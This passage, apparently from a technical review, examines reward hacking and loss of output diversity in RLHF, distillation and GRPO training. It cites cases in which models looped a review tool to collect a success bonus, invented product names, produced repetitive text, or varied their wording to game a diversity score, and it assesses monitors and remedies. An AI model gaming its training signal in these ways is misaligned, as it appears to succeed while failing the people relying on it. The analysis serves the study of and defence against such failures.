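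Mukobi and colleagues measured similarity by applying METEOR, a score designed to compare a machine translation with a reference translation, to pairs of answers from the same test data set. Their collapsed models added apologies, irrelevant platitudes or claims to work in technical support at a large company. Such text can't suit many different questions, so this kind of similarity is reasonable evidence that quality fell. But the researchers also count finding one good reply and repeating it as reward hacking, and in that case each answer might still be good.

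Skalse and colleagues (2022) use a stricter definition, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* summarises. Training counts as reward hacking when it raises the learned reward but lowers the true reward. If $\hat J$ is a policy's average learned reward and $J$ its average true quality, then moving from policy $\pi$ to policy $\pi'$ is hacking when

$$\hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi') < J(\pi)$$

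Variety doesn't appear in this definition. It matters only if $J$ includes it.

Abahana (2026), in *When RLHF Fails*, applies a similar test to individual prompts. He compared the answers of small models, about the size of GPT-2, at successive checkpoints and recorded whether the learned reward and a Claude model's helpfulness score rose or fell. In the most aggressive PPO run, which had no KL penalty, both scores changed in 120 of 256 comparisons:

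| | Judge's score rose | Judge's score fell |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward rose | 26 (stable alignment) | 37 (reward hacking) |
| Learned reward fell | 30 (proxy under-alignment) | 27 (optimization collapse) |

"Optimization collapse" here means that both scores fell, not that the answers became more alike. The scheme has no category for diversity loss, which could occur with any of the four outcomes.

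In one example of reward hacking, a model asked about tax software mentioned H&R Block and TurboTax at an earlier checkpoint, but later recommended "UberTax" and "LyftTax", which don't appear to exist. The learned reward rose from −0.375 to −0.198, while the Claude judge's score fell from 6 to 2 and a second judge's from 7 to 4. Invented product names are not an obvious sign that the model's text has become narrower.

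The counts are weak evidence of systematic hacking. Abahana classed 37 of the 120 comparisons as hacking, but about 34 would have fallen into that class by chance if the reward and the judge's score had moved independently. He also used only one judgement per answer and counted even tiny changes. The scheme is still useful for separating the concepts, whatever the true rate of hacking.

### Three outcomes from the same starting point

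Suppose a reference model answers the goldfish request with good poem A 45% of the time, equally good poem B 45% of the time, and a bad answer the other 10%. Good answers have a true quality of 1 and bad ones 0, so average quality is 0.90. The target distribution depends heavily on the reward model's scores for these answers.

If A scores 1.00, B scores 1.05 and the bad answer scores 0, then at β = 0.01 the target gives B about 99% of the probability. The bad answer disappears, so quality rises to 1.00. The text has narrowed without reward hacking as Skalse and colleagues define it.

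Next, suppose that A and B both score 1 but the reward model overrates the bad answer at 1.2. As with the overvalued phrase earlier, a 0.2-point advantage at β = 0.05 multiplies the bad answer's odds by about 55. Its share rises from 10% to 86% and quality falls to 0.14, so the policy has both hacked the reward and become narrower.

Finally, suppose ten different bad answers share the original 10% equally and all score 1.2. Together they still take 86% of the probability, and quality still falls to 0.14. But each of the ten has 8.6%, so the policy produces a wider mix than before.

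Entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, measures this spread in units called nats. It is zero when one answer has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out.

| | Average learned reward | True quality | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight preference for B | 0.92 → 1.05 | 0.90 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.04 |
| One overrated bad answer | 1.02 → 1.17 | 0.90 → 0.14 | 0.95 → 0.51 |
| Ten overrated bad answers | 1.02 → 1.17 | 0.90 → 0.14 | 1.18 → 2.48 |

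The exponential of the entropy measures the effective number of answers, as in the Vendi score. When the reward overrates ten answers, this number rises from about 3 to 12, even though most of the output is now bad.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* gives a reason to expect several exploits to score equally. A reward model compresses everything people care about into one number, so very different answers can receive the same score. For example, a valid proof and a made-up one might both look convincing, and there are many ways to make up a proof.

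In a real run, however, one of the ten bad answers could by chance become more common early on and then displace the others. Something similar probably happened when GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded a model equally for answering 1 or 2. Hacking that begins with varied answers may therefore still end in collapse.

The first result, with a slight preference for B, also becomes a failure if users value variety. Two requests would yield both good poems 40.5% of the time before training, but only 1.3% of the time after it. If getting both poems is worth more than about a quarter of a point, this loss outweighs the 0.10 gain in average quality. In that case, training has raised the learned reward but lowered the true objective, which meets Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking.

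On that view, Mukobi and colleagues are right to describe endlessly repeating a good reply as reward hacking. The flaw is that the reward model scores each answer separately, so it would not penalize the repetition even if every score were correct.

Under the broader definition introduced earlier, reward hacking also includes gains in reward that leave quality unchanged. Moving from an even split between A and B to B alone is then hacking even if nobody values variety. The term therefore covers any shift between equally good answers that the reward model scores differently, including many shifts that no user would mind.

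### How an exploit can concentrate a policy's output

Hacking does cause narrowing when one exploit gives a higher or more reliable reward than anything else the model could do. *Learning to Present* (Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam, 2026) describes a clear case. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to make business presentations with 14 software tools, in episodes of up to 35 turns. The reward combined checks on the slides, a language model's ratings and a bonus of 0.01 for each successful action.

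After 200 training steps, the model completed 46 of 48 test presentations. At step 300, it took two useful actions and then called the slide-review tool over and over. After 1,000 steps, it called that tool on all 35 turns and never made a slide. The tool always reported success, even when there was nothing to review, so the model received 35 bonuses of 0.01. The average training reward kept rising, from about −0.59 just after step 200 to around −0.1 after step 500.

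A bonus as small as 0.01 can have this effect because the training method, GRPO, rescales the rewards within each group of attempts. Here each group had only two attempts. If one earns 0.01 and the other 0, their average is 0.005 and each reward lies one standard deviation from it, so the rewards become +1 and −1, just as they would if they differed by a whole point. Reviewing also never failed, whereas making a slide could fail and incur a penalty.

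Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam conclude that reward hacking drove mode collapse, and the order of events supports this. But the bonus the model exploited was a fixed rule, not part of a learned reward. They also trained without a KL penalty, and adding one might have slowed the drift towards a single tool.

The reward in Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, comes from a language model. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes answers and a teacher model assesses every token by how likely it would have been to write that token next. The student learns to reduce its KL divergence from the teacher after each piece of text $h$ that the student has written so far:

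$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_S\,\|\,\pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_S(\cdot\mid h)}\big[\log \pi_T(a\mid h)\big] + H\big(\pi_S(\cdot\mid h)\big)$$

Here $\pi_S$ and $\pi_T$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities for the next token $a$, and $H$ is entropy. The first term on the right acts as a reward, and the second favours variety. The teacher therefore works much like a reward model, though nobody trained it on people's choices between answers.

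Cui and colleagues compared two pairs of models on competition mathematics. One student improved, while the other began to write extremely long and repetitive answers:

| | Correct | Cut off at the length limit | Severely repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful pair | 20.9% → 37.1% | 12.5% → 16.5% | 0% → 0% |
| Collapsed pair | 0.2% → 5.4% | 4.1% → 99.4% | 4.2% → 38.0% |

The teacher in the collapsed pair rarely wrote such text itself. Only 2.1% of its answers reached the limit, and none were severely repetitive. But when Cui and colleagues ranked the untrained student's answers by how strongly the teacher's signal favoured them, the top tenth were unusually long and repetitive, and almost none were correct. A likely reason is that the teacher only has to predict the next token, and once the student has repeated a sentence several times, another repetition is easy to predict, even for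 a model that would never have started repeating itself.

An experiment by Cui and colleagues supports the claim that this signal caused the collapse. They kept the same teacher but stopped the student from learning from answers that reached the length limit. The student recovered from its long, repetitive answers, and its average accuracy on four mathematics tests was 13.2% instead of 10.2%.

Cui and colleagues call the collapse reward hacking, but the table shows that accuracy rose by five percentage points during it. If quality means only correct final answers, this run doesn't meet Skalse and colleagues' definition. It meets the definition if quality also includes whether responses are readable and whether they end, and if the losses in those outweigh the gain in accuracy.

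### Whether low variety leads to hacking

Diversity loss could plausibly also cause reward hacking, because a policy in reinforcement learning can only learn from answers it writes. If it stops writing its best answers, an exploit may earn the highest reward among those that remain.

Suppose that, in the example with one overrated bad answer, the reference model also writes an excellent poem once in 1,000 attempts, and the reward model gives it 1.5. At β = 0.05, the target distribution gives this poem a probability of 78% and the bad answer 19%, so average quality is 0.81 if the poem's quality counts as 1. If earlier training had reduced the poem's probability to one in a million, the bad answer would get 86% and average quality would be about 0.14.

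Narrowing can also protect against reward hacking. If earlier training had instead reduced the bad answer from 10% to 0.001%, its share of the original target would be only 0.05%. So the effect of low variety depends on whether the missing answers were good or were exploits.

Cui and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that training makes good answers harder to find. Their original student solved 73 problems from three years of a mathematics competition at least once. After successful training, it solved 65 of these with one teacher and 63 with another. The comparison somewhat favours the original student because it got up to 1,024 attempts at some problems, while the trained students got 256. It also doesn't show that the students turned to exploits because correct answers had become harder to find.

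Another of their experiments suggests the opposite. When they repeated the collapsed run with a student that had first gone through SFT, long, repetitive answers never came to dominate. This student rarely wrote such answers before the run, so the teacher had few to reinforce. SFT often makes a model less varied, yet here it made later training less prone to this failure. Mukobi and colleagues likewise found that starting from an instruction-tuned model made it easier to get high rewards without the answers becoming very similar.

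Low variety could also leave mistakes in the reward model uncorrected. Developers sometimes collect new human comparisons of the policy's answers and use them to retrain the reward model. In the example with a slight preference for B, 1,000 random pairs from the reference model would include about 405 comparisons between A and B, while 1,000 from the trained policy would include about 13. If people are evenly divided, developers could estimate their preference to within about 5 percentage points from 405 comparisons, but only to within about 27 from 13. They would struggle to discover that people like A as much as B unless they also collected comparisons of answers from an earlier model.

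*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a related process in which the policy and its evaluator adapt to each other and preserve their shared blind spots. The survey offers this as part of a general hypothesis about reward hacking, so it doesn't establish that low variety is responsible. A direct test would train several policies on the same reward. Before training, they would have equal average quality and write the same exploit equally often, but their other answers would differ in variety. If the less varied policies lost more quality, low variety would be a cause of hacking.

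The evidence is therefore much stronger that exploits cause narrowing than that narrowing causes exploitation.

### Whether falling diversity gives a useful warning

Developers need some sign of reward hacking beyond the measures they usually track during training. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that the learned reward can rise and the KL divergence can stay within its limit while quality falls. It offers no alternative to a separate quality check, which it says developers often skip or run only at the end.

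Adding a measure of diversity doesn't solve the problem. In the examples with one and ten overrated answers, the policies end with the same reward, quality and KL divergence from the reference model (1.58 nats), but entropy falls in one example and rises in the other. Entropy falls most in the example with a slight preference for B, where quality improves.

Counting only good answers, as Shypula and colleagues do, doesn't separate these cases either, because the expected number of different good poems in ten attempts falls from about two to about one in all three. Anyone who can tell which poems are good can detect the fall in quality directly.

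Real training runs show the same difficulty. Cui and colleagues measured how similar each student's answers to the same problem were. The answers became more similar in both the successful and the collapsed run, though much more sharply in the collapsed one, so a warning triggered by any fall in diversity would have gone off in both. Models trained on verifiable rewards also give less varied answers as they learn to solve more problems.

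Variation in rewards can also be falsely reassuring. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam first took the widely varying rewards at step 300 as a sign of healthy diversity. They later found that the variation came from behavior left over from the original model, and that the trained model was already stuck in the reviewing loop.

Abahana tested whether measurements taken at one checkpoint could predict hacking by the next. His statistical model used the earlier scores, KL divergence, answer length, repetition and two measures of varied wording. It flagged 79% of the later cases of hacking, but only 17% of its warnings were correct, or about 30 of 180 on his test set.

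The measures of wording gave mixed results. Hacking was more likely after answers with fewer different word pairs, as one would expect if low variety were a warning sign, but also after answers with more different single words and less repetition. These measures describe variety within one answer, so they can't show whether a model gives everyone the same answer. They are also correlated with each other, which makes their separate effects hard to interpret.

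The strongest predictor of hacking was a high score from the judge at the earlier checkpoint, and a low learned reward also predicted it. This may be partly regression to the mean, since an unusually high judge's score is likely to fall and an unusually low reward is likely to rise, which together meet Abahana's definition of hacking. He also let the same prompts appear in both the training and test data, so the model might predict hacking less well on new prompts.

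### Energy loss and other internal signals

Some researchers look inside the network instead. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, measure how much the numbers passing through the model's final layer shrink:

$$\Delta E = \|h^{\text{in}}\|_1 - \|h^{\text{out}}\|_1$$

Here $h^{\text{in}}$ and $h^{\text{out}}$ are the lists of numbers that enter and leave the layer, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in a list. If the values 3, −2 and 1 go in and 2, −1 and 1 come out, the energy loss is 6 − 4 = 2. The researchers average this loss over all the tokens in an answer.

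They found that energy loss rose during reward training in four models, on both conversations and summaries. It tended to rise most for answers classed as hacking. For conversations, GPT-4 classified the answers, and its labels matched those of two human experts in 97.5% of 200 cases.

However, Miao and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to label an answer as hacking if it contained much irrelevant material, refused a harmless request or kept repeating the same idea. These labels don't depend on whether the learned reward rose. They also count redundancy as hacking by definition, which could create a link between hacking and repetitive text. Miao and colleagues also report that answers from ordinary PPO got worse late in training, according to GPT-4's evaluations, which fits the usual meaning of reward hacking better.

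Miao and colleagues also connect energy loss to diversity by deriving an upper limit on the entropy of the model's output:

$$H(Y) \le \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta E + \alpha)^2\big] + \log\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}$$

The constant $\sigma$ is positive, and $\alpha$ is the average size of the layer's output minus the average size of its input. They argue that, up to a threshold, greater energy loss lowers the limit on entropy.

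But by these definitions, $\alpha$ is minus the average energy loss, so the expected value in the formula is the variance of energy loss. If energy loss rose by 2 for every answer, the variance and the limit would stay the same. A second theorem uses the average squared size of the output, which does fall as the output shrinks, but this quantity is larger than the variance it replaces. Even if the limit fell, that wouldn't prove that entropy had fallen. The proof also assumes that each prompt completely determines the answer, so it can't describe how much answers to the same prompt vary.

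The experimental link between energy loss and bad answers doesn't depend on this theory. But because energy loss also rises in successful training, a monitor needs a threshold for an excessive rise, and some normal answers will exceed it. Suppose the monitor flags 90% of hacked answers and 5% of normal ones. If 2% of 10,000 answers are hacked, it will flag 180 hacked answers and 490 normal ones, so nearly three quarters of the flagged answers will be normal.

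*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a reward model's internal representation of each answer to measure how far the policy's answers are from the SFT model's. It reports the share of answers that would be very unusual for the SFT model, for example those at a distance that the SFT model's answers would reach less than 1% of the time. Because this measures how unfamiliar the answers are rather than how varied they are, it could detect ten new kinds of bad answer as easily as one. But it might miss an exploit that the SFT model already used fairly often, like the bad answer that began at 10%.

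Falling diversity is most informative when answers to different questions start to share the same text. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an auditing agent that looks for such patterns in answers saved throughout training. It scans broadly for suspicious patterns, finds a period in which one becomes common, and narrows that period to locate when the pattern began. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints can reveal a hack but not when it emerged.

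The agent succeeded in three cases, which mainly involved repeated words, structures or templates. Detecting subtler hacks may require comparing the meanings of answers or having people review them. For instance, if a policy learned to hide a different false step in every argument, its answers could remain varied while becoming less reliable, and only someone who checked the arguments would notice.

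## Whether methods that preserve diversity also reduce reward hacking

Several training methods aim to keep a model's answers varied while its reward rises. Most change the objective or the choice of training examples but not the reward model, so they also test explanations for the narrowing. If the objective is the main cause, changing it should restore variety even though the reward model's biases and errors remain. The restored variety should also raise quality if narrowing pushes a policy towards exploits, but lower it if most of the lost text was bad.

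Only a judge that wasn't used in training can show whether quality rose or fell, because answers that exploit the training reward also score highly on it.

### The KL penalty as a safeguard

Developers have long used the KL penalty both to limit overoptimisation and to preserve variety. In the 2023 comparison mentioned earlier, Mukobi and colleagues found that the penalty kept answers varied under their training method, SuperHF, but slightly lowered the reward.

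The effect on reward hacking is less clear. The researchers scored answers with a second reward model, trained on different prompts, but its scores usually agreed with the first model's, so it could easily have missed errors that the two shared. They also had GPT-4 judge 640 pairs of answers from eight models. The SuperHF model that started from an instruction-tuned model ranked first. The one that started from a pretrained model and both RLHF models did badly, which Mukobi and colleagues suggest may be due to overoptimisation. The experiment shows that the penalty preserved variety, but GPT-4 did not compare the runs with and without it, so we can't tell whether it also preserved quality.

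SuperHF's penalty also averages over the original model's text, while the standard penalty averages over text from the model being trained. By the formulas given earlier, SuperHF's version suppresses rare kinds of answer less, so its result may not apply to ordinary RLHF. Evidence on the standard penalty is mixed. Kirk and colleagues' summaries became less varied as the penalty's weight, β, rose, and Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early.

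In 2025 and 2026, whether developers use the penalty has depended largely on the kind of reward. Many developers of reasoning models have dropped it, and the Olmo 3 developers did not use it in their final stage. Researchers who train on learned rewards often keep it, but Slocum et al. and GX-Chen et al. report usual strengths of only 0.001 to 0.1. GX-Chen et al. also cite evidence that some GRPO users may have applied the reversed penalty when they meant to apply the standard one.

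### Rare but enormous errors

Kwa and colleagues (2024) argue in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that errors become rarer only slowly as they get larger. A policy can then gain a lot of reward from a few hugely overrated answers while staying close to the reference model.

Suppose that answers overrated by at least $t$ points make up a share $P(t)$ of the reference model's output. If a policy writes such answers with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise copies the reference model, then

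$$\text{gain in reward} \ge \varepsilon\, t, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \varepsilon \ln\frac{\varepsilon}{P(t)}$$

If $P(t) = 1/t^2$, one answer in 100 million is overrated by at least 10,000 points. A policy that writes these answers 1% of the time gains at least 100 points on average, but its KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.13. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.013 points.

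If the errors instead follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point, an error of 10,000 points has a probability of about $e^{-50{,}000{,}000}$. Writing such answers 1% of the time would then incur a penalty of about 50,000 points, far more than the gain, so the penalty would prevent this.

In the heavy-tailed example, 99% of the policy's answers are as varied as the reference model's, so neither the KL divergence nor a diversity score would clearly show the problem. Further training would increase the share of overrated answers, because the target distribution at β = 0.1 would consist almost entirely of them. Kwa and colleagues' measurements of actual reward models were consistent with light-tailed errors, so this failure is possible but probably not common. Capping the reward would prevent it.

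### Equal probability for every good answer

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a change to the reward called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). For each batch of sampled answers, the steps are:

1. Choose a threshold for a good answer, such as a high percentile of the rewards in the batch.
2. Among the answers that reach it, find the one that the reference model is most likely to write. This is the anchor, $z$.
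3. Give every good answer $y$ the reward $R(z) + \beta\big(\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$.
4. Leave the other rewards unchanged and train as usual.

The target distribution multiplies an answer's reference probability by the exponential of its reward divided by β. With the new reward, the reference probability of $y$ cancels:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\; e^{R(z)/\beta}\; \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)\; e^{R(z)/\beta}$$

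The result is the same for every good answer, so all of them are equally likely in the target.

In the earlier goldfish example, the reference model writes 60% rhyming poems, 30% free verse and 10% haiku, which score 2.0, 1.8 and 1.5. If each kind is treated as a single answer and the threshold is 1.7, then at β = 0.1 rhyme is the anchor and keeps its score of 2.0, while free verse's score rises to 2.07. The target then has about 50% rhyme, 50% free verse and almost no haiku, whereas the ordinary target has 94% rhyme. With a threshold of 1.4, each kind would get a third. Which kinds survive therefore depends on the threshold and still depends on the reward model's scores.

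MARA also removes any advantage from scoring far above the threshold, so an answer overrated by 10,000 points gets no more probability than any other answer above the threshold. However, the reward now favours rare answers, which may be rare because they are original or because they are bad. It also favours long answers, since a longer text usually has a lower probability.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA in the creative-writing experiment in which RLOO hardly narrowed the answers of Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model. They also trained the model with GRPO, and scored answers to test prompts with a second reward model that they had not used in training:

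| | Training reward | Second reward model | Different answers out of ten | Embedding diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 ± 0.08 | 4.01 ± 0.25 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 ± 0.10 | 3.96 ± 0.25 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 ± 0.10 | 3.88 ± 0.24 | 0.192 |
| MARA, standard penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 ± 0.10 | 4.14 ± 0.23 | 0.186 |
| MARA, reversed penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 4.62 ± 0.26 | 0.193 |

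MARA with the reversed penalty earned slightly less training reward than RLOO but scored higher on the second reward model, as would be expected if it exploited the training reward model less. The 0.32 gap in the second score is about 2.1 times its standard error if the two errors are independent, and would arise by chance about 3% of the time. However, this was the better of two MARA runs, and the other, which used the standard penalty, was ahead by only 1.2 standard errors. No ordinary run was labelled as using the reversed penalty, so some of the gain could come from the penalty rather than MARA.

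The second reward model is not a human judge either, and it may share the first one's bias toward length or formatting. Mukobi and colleagues' two reward models largely agreed with each other. The two columns of rewards also come from different prompts, so the contrast between them does not reflect only the change of reward model.

The evidence on variety is mixed too. MARA with the reversed penalty gave a larger number of distinct answers than RLOO, by about two standard errors, but its embedding diversity was no higher than RLOO's and remained below the original model's. GX-Chen and colleagues say in their project summary that MARA improves diversity with no loss in quality. The table is consistent with that quality claim, but it doesn't establish that MARA reduces reward hacking.

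### Separating variety from closeness to the reference

Slocum and colleagues' method, Soft Preference Learning, splits the KL penalty into two parts. One is the policy's entropy $H(\pi)$. The other is the cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which is high when the policy writes text that the reference model finds unlikely. Each part gets its own weight:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

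When α and β are equal, the penalty is the standard one. Increasing α has the same effect as adding the entropy bonus described earlier. It flattens the ordinary target by raising every answer's probability to the power β/α and then rescaling. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.2, the goldfish target becomes 77% rhyme, 20% free verse and 3% haiku.

Slocum and colleagues call α/β a global temperature because it applies to whole answers. Raising the ordinary temperature flattens the probabilities for each token separately, so the small risk of a nonsensical token accumulates over the answer. If each token has a 1% chance of being nonsense, 87% of 200-token answers contain at least one nonsensical token.

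Flattening the target weakens the reward model's errors, but it weakens its correct judgments by the same factor. In an earlier example, a reference model wrote two good poems 45% of the time each and a bad answer 10% of the time. The good poems scored 1 and the bad answer scored 1.2. In another version, ten different bad answers shared the 10%. At β = 0.05, the share of bad answers in each target would be:

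| | One overrated answer | Ten overrated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 10% |
| Standard penalty | 86% | 86% |
| Separate weights, α = 0.1 | 64% | 85% |
| MARA, threshold 0.9 | 33% | 83% |

Both methods help when there is one exploit and barely help when there are ten, because they spread probability over every answer that scores well, whether or not the answer is good. MARA can even make a bad answer more likely than the standard target would. If the single bad answer had started with a probability of 0.001%, the standard target would give it only 0.05%, but MARA's would still give it a third.

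In the main experiment, Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on human preferences, either with DPO or with their own method. They compared DPO at several sampling temperatures with their method at global temperatures from 1 to 11, using three measures of quality and three of variety. In all nine pairings of a quality measure with a variety measure, their method offered a better trade-off than raising DPO's ordinary temperature. In six, it also beat alternative sampling methods, which exclude the least likely tokens.

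One quality measure was fairly independent of the training reward, because GPT-4o mini judged answers to a separate set of difficult requests. Quality still eventually fell as variety rose, so the method reduced the loss of quality that came with variety, but the results don't show that more variety generally improved answers. The other two quality measures were a reward model trained on the same preference data and closeness to the reference model, and neither is a good test for reward hacking.

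Results were somewhat better on tests with definite answers. On two multiple-choice tests, global temperatures slightly above 1 gave higher accuracy and better-calibrated probabilities than DPO. On the hardest school mathematics problems, the new method did 10% better than DPO when each model had 128 attempts, but DPO did best on easy and medium problems. Extra variety therefore helped most when the model's usual approach failed and it could try many others.

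### Choosing rare answers as the preferred ones

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), introduced by Lanchantin and colleagues, keeps DPO's loss but trains on different pairs of answers. For each prompt, the model writes a pool of answers and a reward model scores them. Ordinary DPO in this setting would use the highest-scoring answer as the winner and the lowest-scoring as the loser.

DivPO groups the answers with the highest scores and those with the lowest. Each group covers a percentage ρ of the range between the lowest and highest scores. If scores run from 1.0 to 2.0 and ρ is 30%, the high group starts at 1.7 and the low group ends at 1.3. The winner is the rarest answer in the high group, and the loser is the most common answer in the low group. Rarity can be measured by how improbable an answer is under the model, by how unusual its words are, or by using another language model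 as a judge.

This should weaken a common tic, since an answer full of stock phrases is unlikely to be the rarest of the high-scoring answers. But training would favour a rare exploit as soon as it scored high enough to join that group.

Lanchantin and colleagues first tested DivPO on the random-person task in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct overused the name Astrid. The training reward only checked the format, so a different reward model could judge quality independently. Across 10,000 attempts, the average share of names, cities and jobs that were unique was 24% before training, 9% after DPO and 54% after DivPO, with both methods trained on newly written answers. The quality scores were nearly identical, at 0.141, 0.139 and 0.141 respectively. DivPO therefore greatly increased variety without a measurable change in quality. However, the quality scorer rated one person at a time, so it could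 not penalize repeated names, and it may not detect when a rare name is unnatural.

In the next task, models listed five words that could appear in a story with a given title. With ρ at 30%, DivPO's words were 74.6% more varied than DPO's, but their quality was 6.4% lower. Their quality was 39.6% higher than the original model's, though some of that gain may come from following the format, because an answer without exactly five words scored zero. The original model then used the words to write full stories. The stories based on DivPO's lists had 814 different words per set of 16, compared with 708 for DPO's, and scored 0.160 instead of 0.164. In both story tasks, the reward model that chose the training pairs also scored the results, so the results can't show whether DivPO reduced hacking.

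### Multiplying quality by diversity

A later method offers a stronger test, because its developers used outside judges and compared it with DivPO. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, call it Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning (DARLING). For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers, and a trained classifier decides whether each pair means the same thing. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it. Its reward is then

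$$r_{\text{DARLING}}(y_i) = r(y_i) \times \text{diversity}(y_i)$$

Suppose the policy writes eight goldfish poems that all score 2.0. Six are about circling the bowl, one is about memory and one is about a fairground prize. Each of the six differs from two of the other seven, so its diversity is 2/7 and its reward falls to 0.57. The other two differ from all the others, so they keep their 2.0. Ordinary training would treat all eight equally, while DARLING makes the rare themes more likely.

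Multiplication avoids the need to choose a separate weight for diversity, but it makes the result depend on the reward model's zero point. Adding ten points to every score changes nothing in a Bradley-Terry reward model or in ordinary training, but with multiplication it would widen the gap between a common and a rare poem from 1.43 points to 8.57.

An exploit earns less reward as it spreads, because more of the other answers match it. In the example with one overrated answer, ignoring the KL penalty, the rewards balance when bad answers make up 41% of the output. With ten exploits that the classifier treats as different, the rewards balance only when every answer is bad. Each exploit would then make up 10% of the output and earn 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, more than the 1 that a good poem could earn.

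Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 real user requests, with a learned reward for quality and eight answers per request. GPT-4o judged general answers and creative writing by their win rates against other models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged a second creative writing test. The last column counts different answers out of ten on NoveltyBench:

| | General win rate | Creative win rate | Claude's creative rating | Different answers |
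|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.9% | 7.1% | 636 | 5.28 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 54.4% | 639 | 4.34 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 61.1% | 659 | 2.08 |
| GRPO without rescaling | 52.6% | 68.1% | not given | 2.28 |
| DARLING with rescaling | 51.6% | 69.7% | not given | 3.35 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 68.8% | 905 | 5.49 |

The GRPO result is strong evidence that training on a learned reward can narrow text. The number of distinct answers fell by more than half in one stage, a much larger drop than GX-Chen and colleagues saw with a smaller model. DARLING used the same reward model for quality and ended with more distinct answers than before training, so the reward model's biases and errors did not make the narrowing unavoidable.

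Outside judges also preferred DARLING's answers to ordinary GRPO's, but not all of that improvement came from diversity. DARLING also leaves out GRPO's rescaling of rewards within each group, the step that gave a bonus of 0.01 so much influence in the experiment with business presentations. Removing the rescaling from GRPO, without adding the diversity score, raised the creative win rate from 61.1% to 68.1%, almost as high as DARLING's 68.8%. When neither method rescaled rewards, the diversity score added about 2.6 points to the general win rate and had no clear effect on the creative one. When both did, it added 2.9 points to the general win rate and 8.6 to the creative one.

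This makes reward noise a plausible part of the explanation, because many of the small differences that rescaling magnifies may be errors. Removing the step also raised the number of different answers, from 2.08 to only 2.28 for GRPO but from 3.35 to 5.49 for DARLING. Much of DARLING's variety therefore depended on this change as well as on the diversity score.

Claude rated DARLING's writing much higher than GRPO's, 905 compared with 659. This is the best sign that variety improved the writing, though Li and colleagues don't report Claude's rating for GRPO without rescaling. Their 70-billion-parameter model showed the same overall pattern. With DARLING, it had a general win rate of 80.4% and gave 4.26 different answers, compared with 73.3% and 2.31 with GRPO. All these judges were language models, which may share a reward model's preferences.

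More varied answers can follow a request less closely, and the scores may not reflect this. In one example, a user asked for a single suggestion for a wallet shop, without the reasoning. Before DARLING training, the 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" four times. After it, the model suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, with a lengthy justification each time.

On math problems, DARLING raised a 4-billion-parameter model's first-attempt accuracy from 23.4% to 26.9%, and its chance of getting at least one correct answer in 128 attempts from 53.4% to 61.0%. This is the clearest case of variety improving quality. A program checked the answers, so the improvement probably came from the policy exploring more solutions, not from it ceasing to exploit a faulty scorer.

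Sinha and colleagues proposed inverse probability scaling, which also relies on how often answers recur within a group. It divides each answer's reward by the share of the group that reached the same outcome. If two correct outcomes make up 75% and 25% of a group, the rarer one gets three times the reward. On three kinds of reasoning problem with several valid solutions, the method found 44%, 90% and 61% of the solutions, compared with 16%, 32% and 10% for GRPO.

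None of those experiments used a learned reward, so they can't show whether the method reduces exploitation of one. The method would also need adapting for open-ended text. If all 16 poems in a group have different wording, each makes up one sixteenth of the group and the scaling favours none of them. A classifier would first have to group the poems that count as the same.

### When the diversity score is gamed

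A policy can also exploit a diversity score used in training. Li and colleagues found this when they replaced DARLING's classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appear in no other answer in the group. On mathematics problems, the policy often switched to another language or commented on how hard the problem was, which created new word sequences without adding a new solution. First-attempt accuracy was 22.5%, slightly below the 23.4% from training with no diversity reward.

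The same word count did better for general requests. GPT-4o's creative win rate was 71.9%, at least as high as with the classifier. But the model gave only 3.59 different answers out of ten, compared with 5.49 with the classifier, evidently because it had learned to vary its wording more than its ideas.

The classifier is less likely to count a reworded answer as a new one, but it isn't an independent check because Li and colleagues trained it on the same human labels as NoveltyBench's own classifier. If both classifiers count the same answer with a different justification as a new answer, training will raise the benchmark score by making the model produce more justifications. In an independent test, people who didn't provide those labels would group the answers by meaning.

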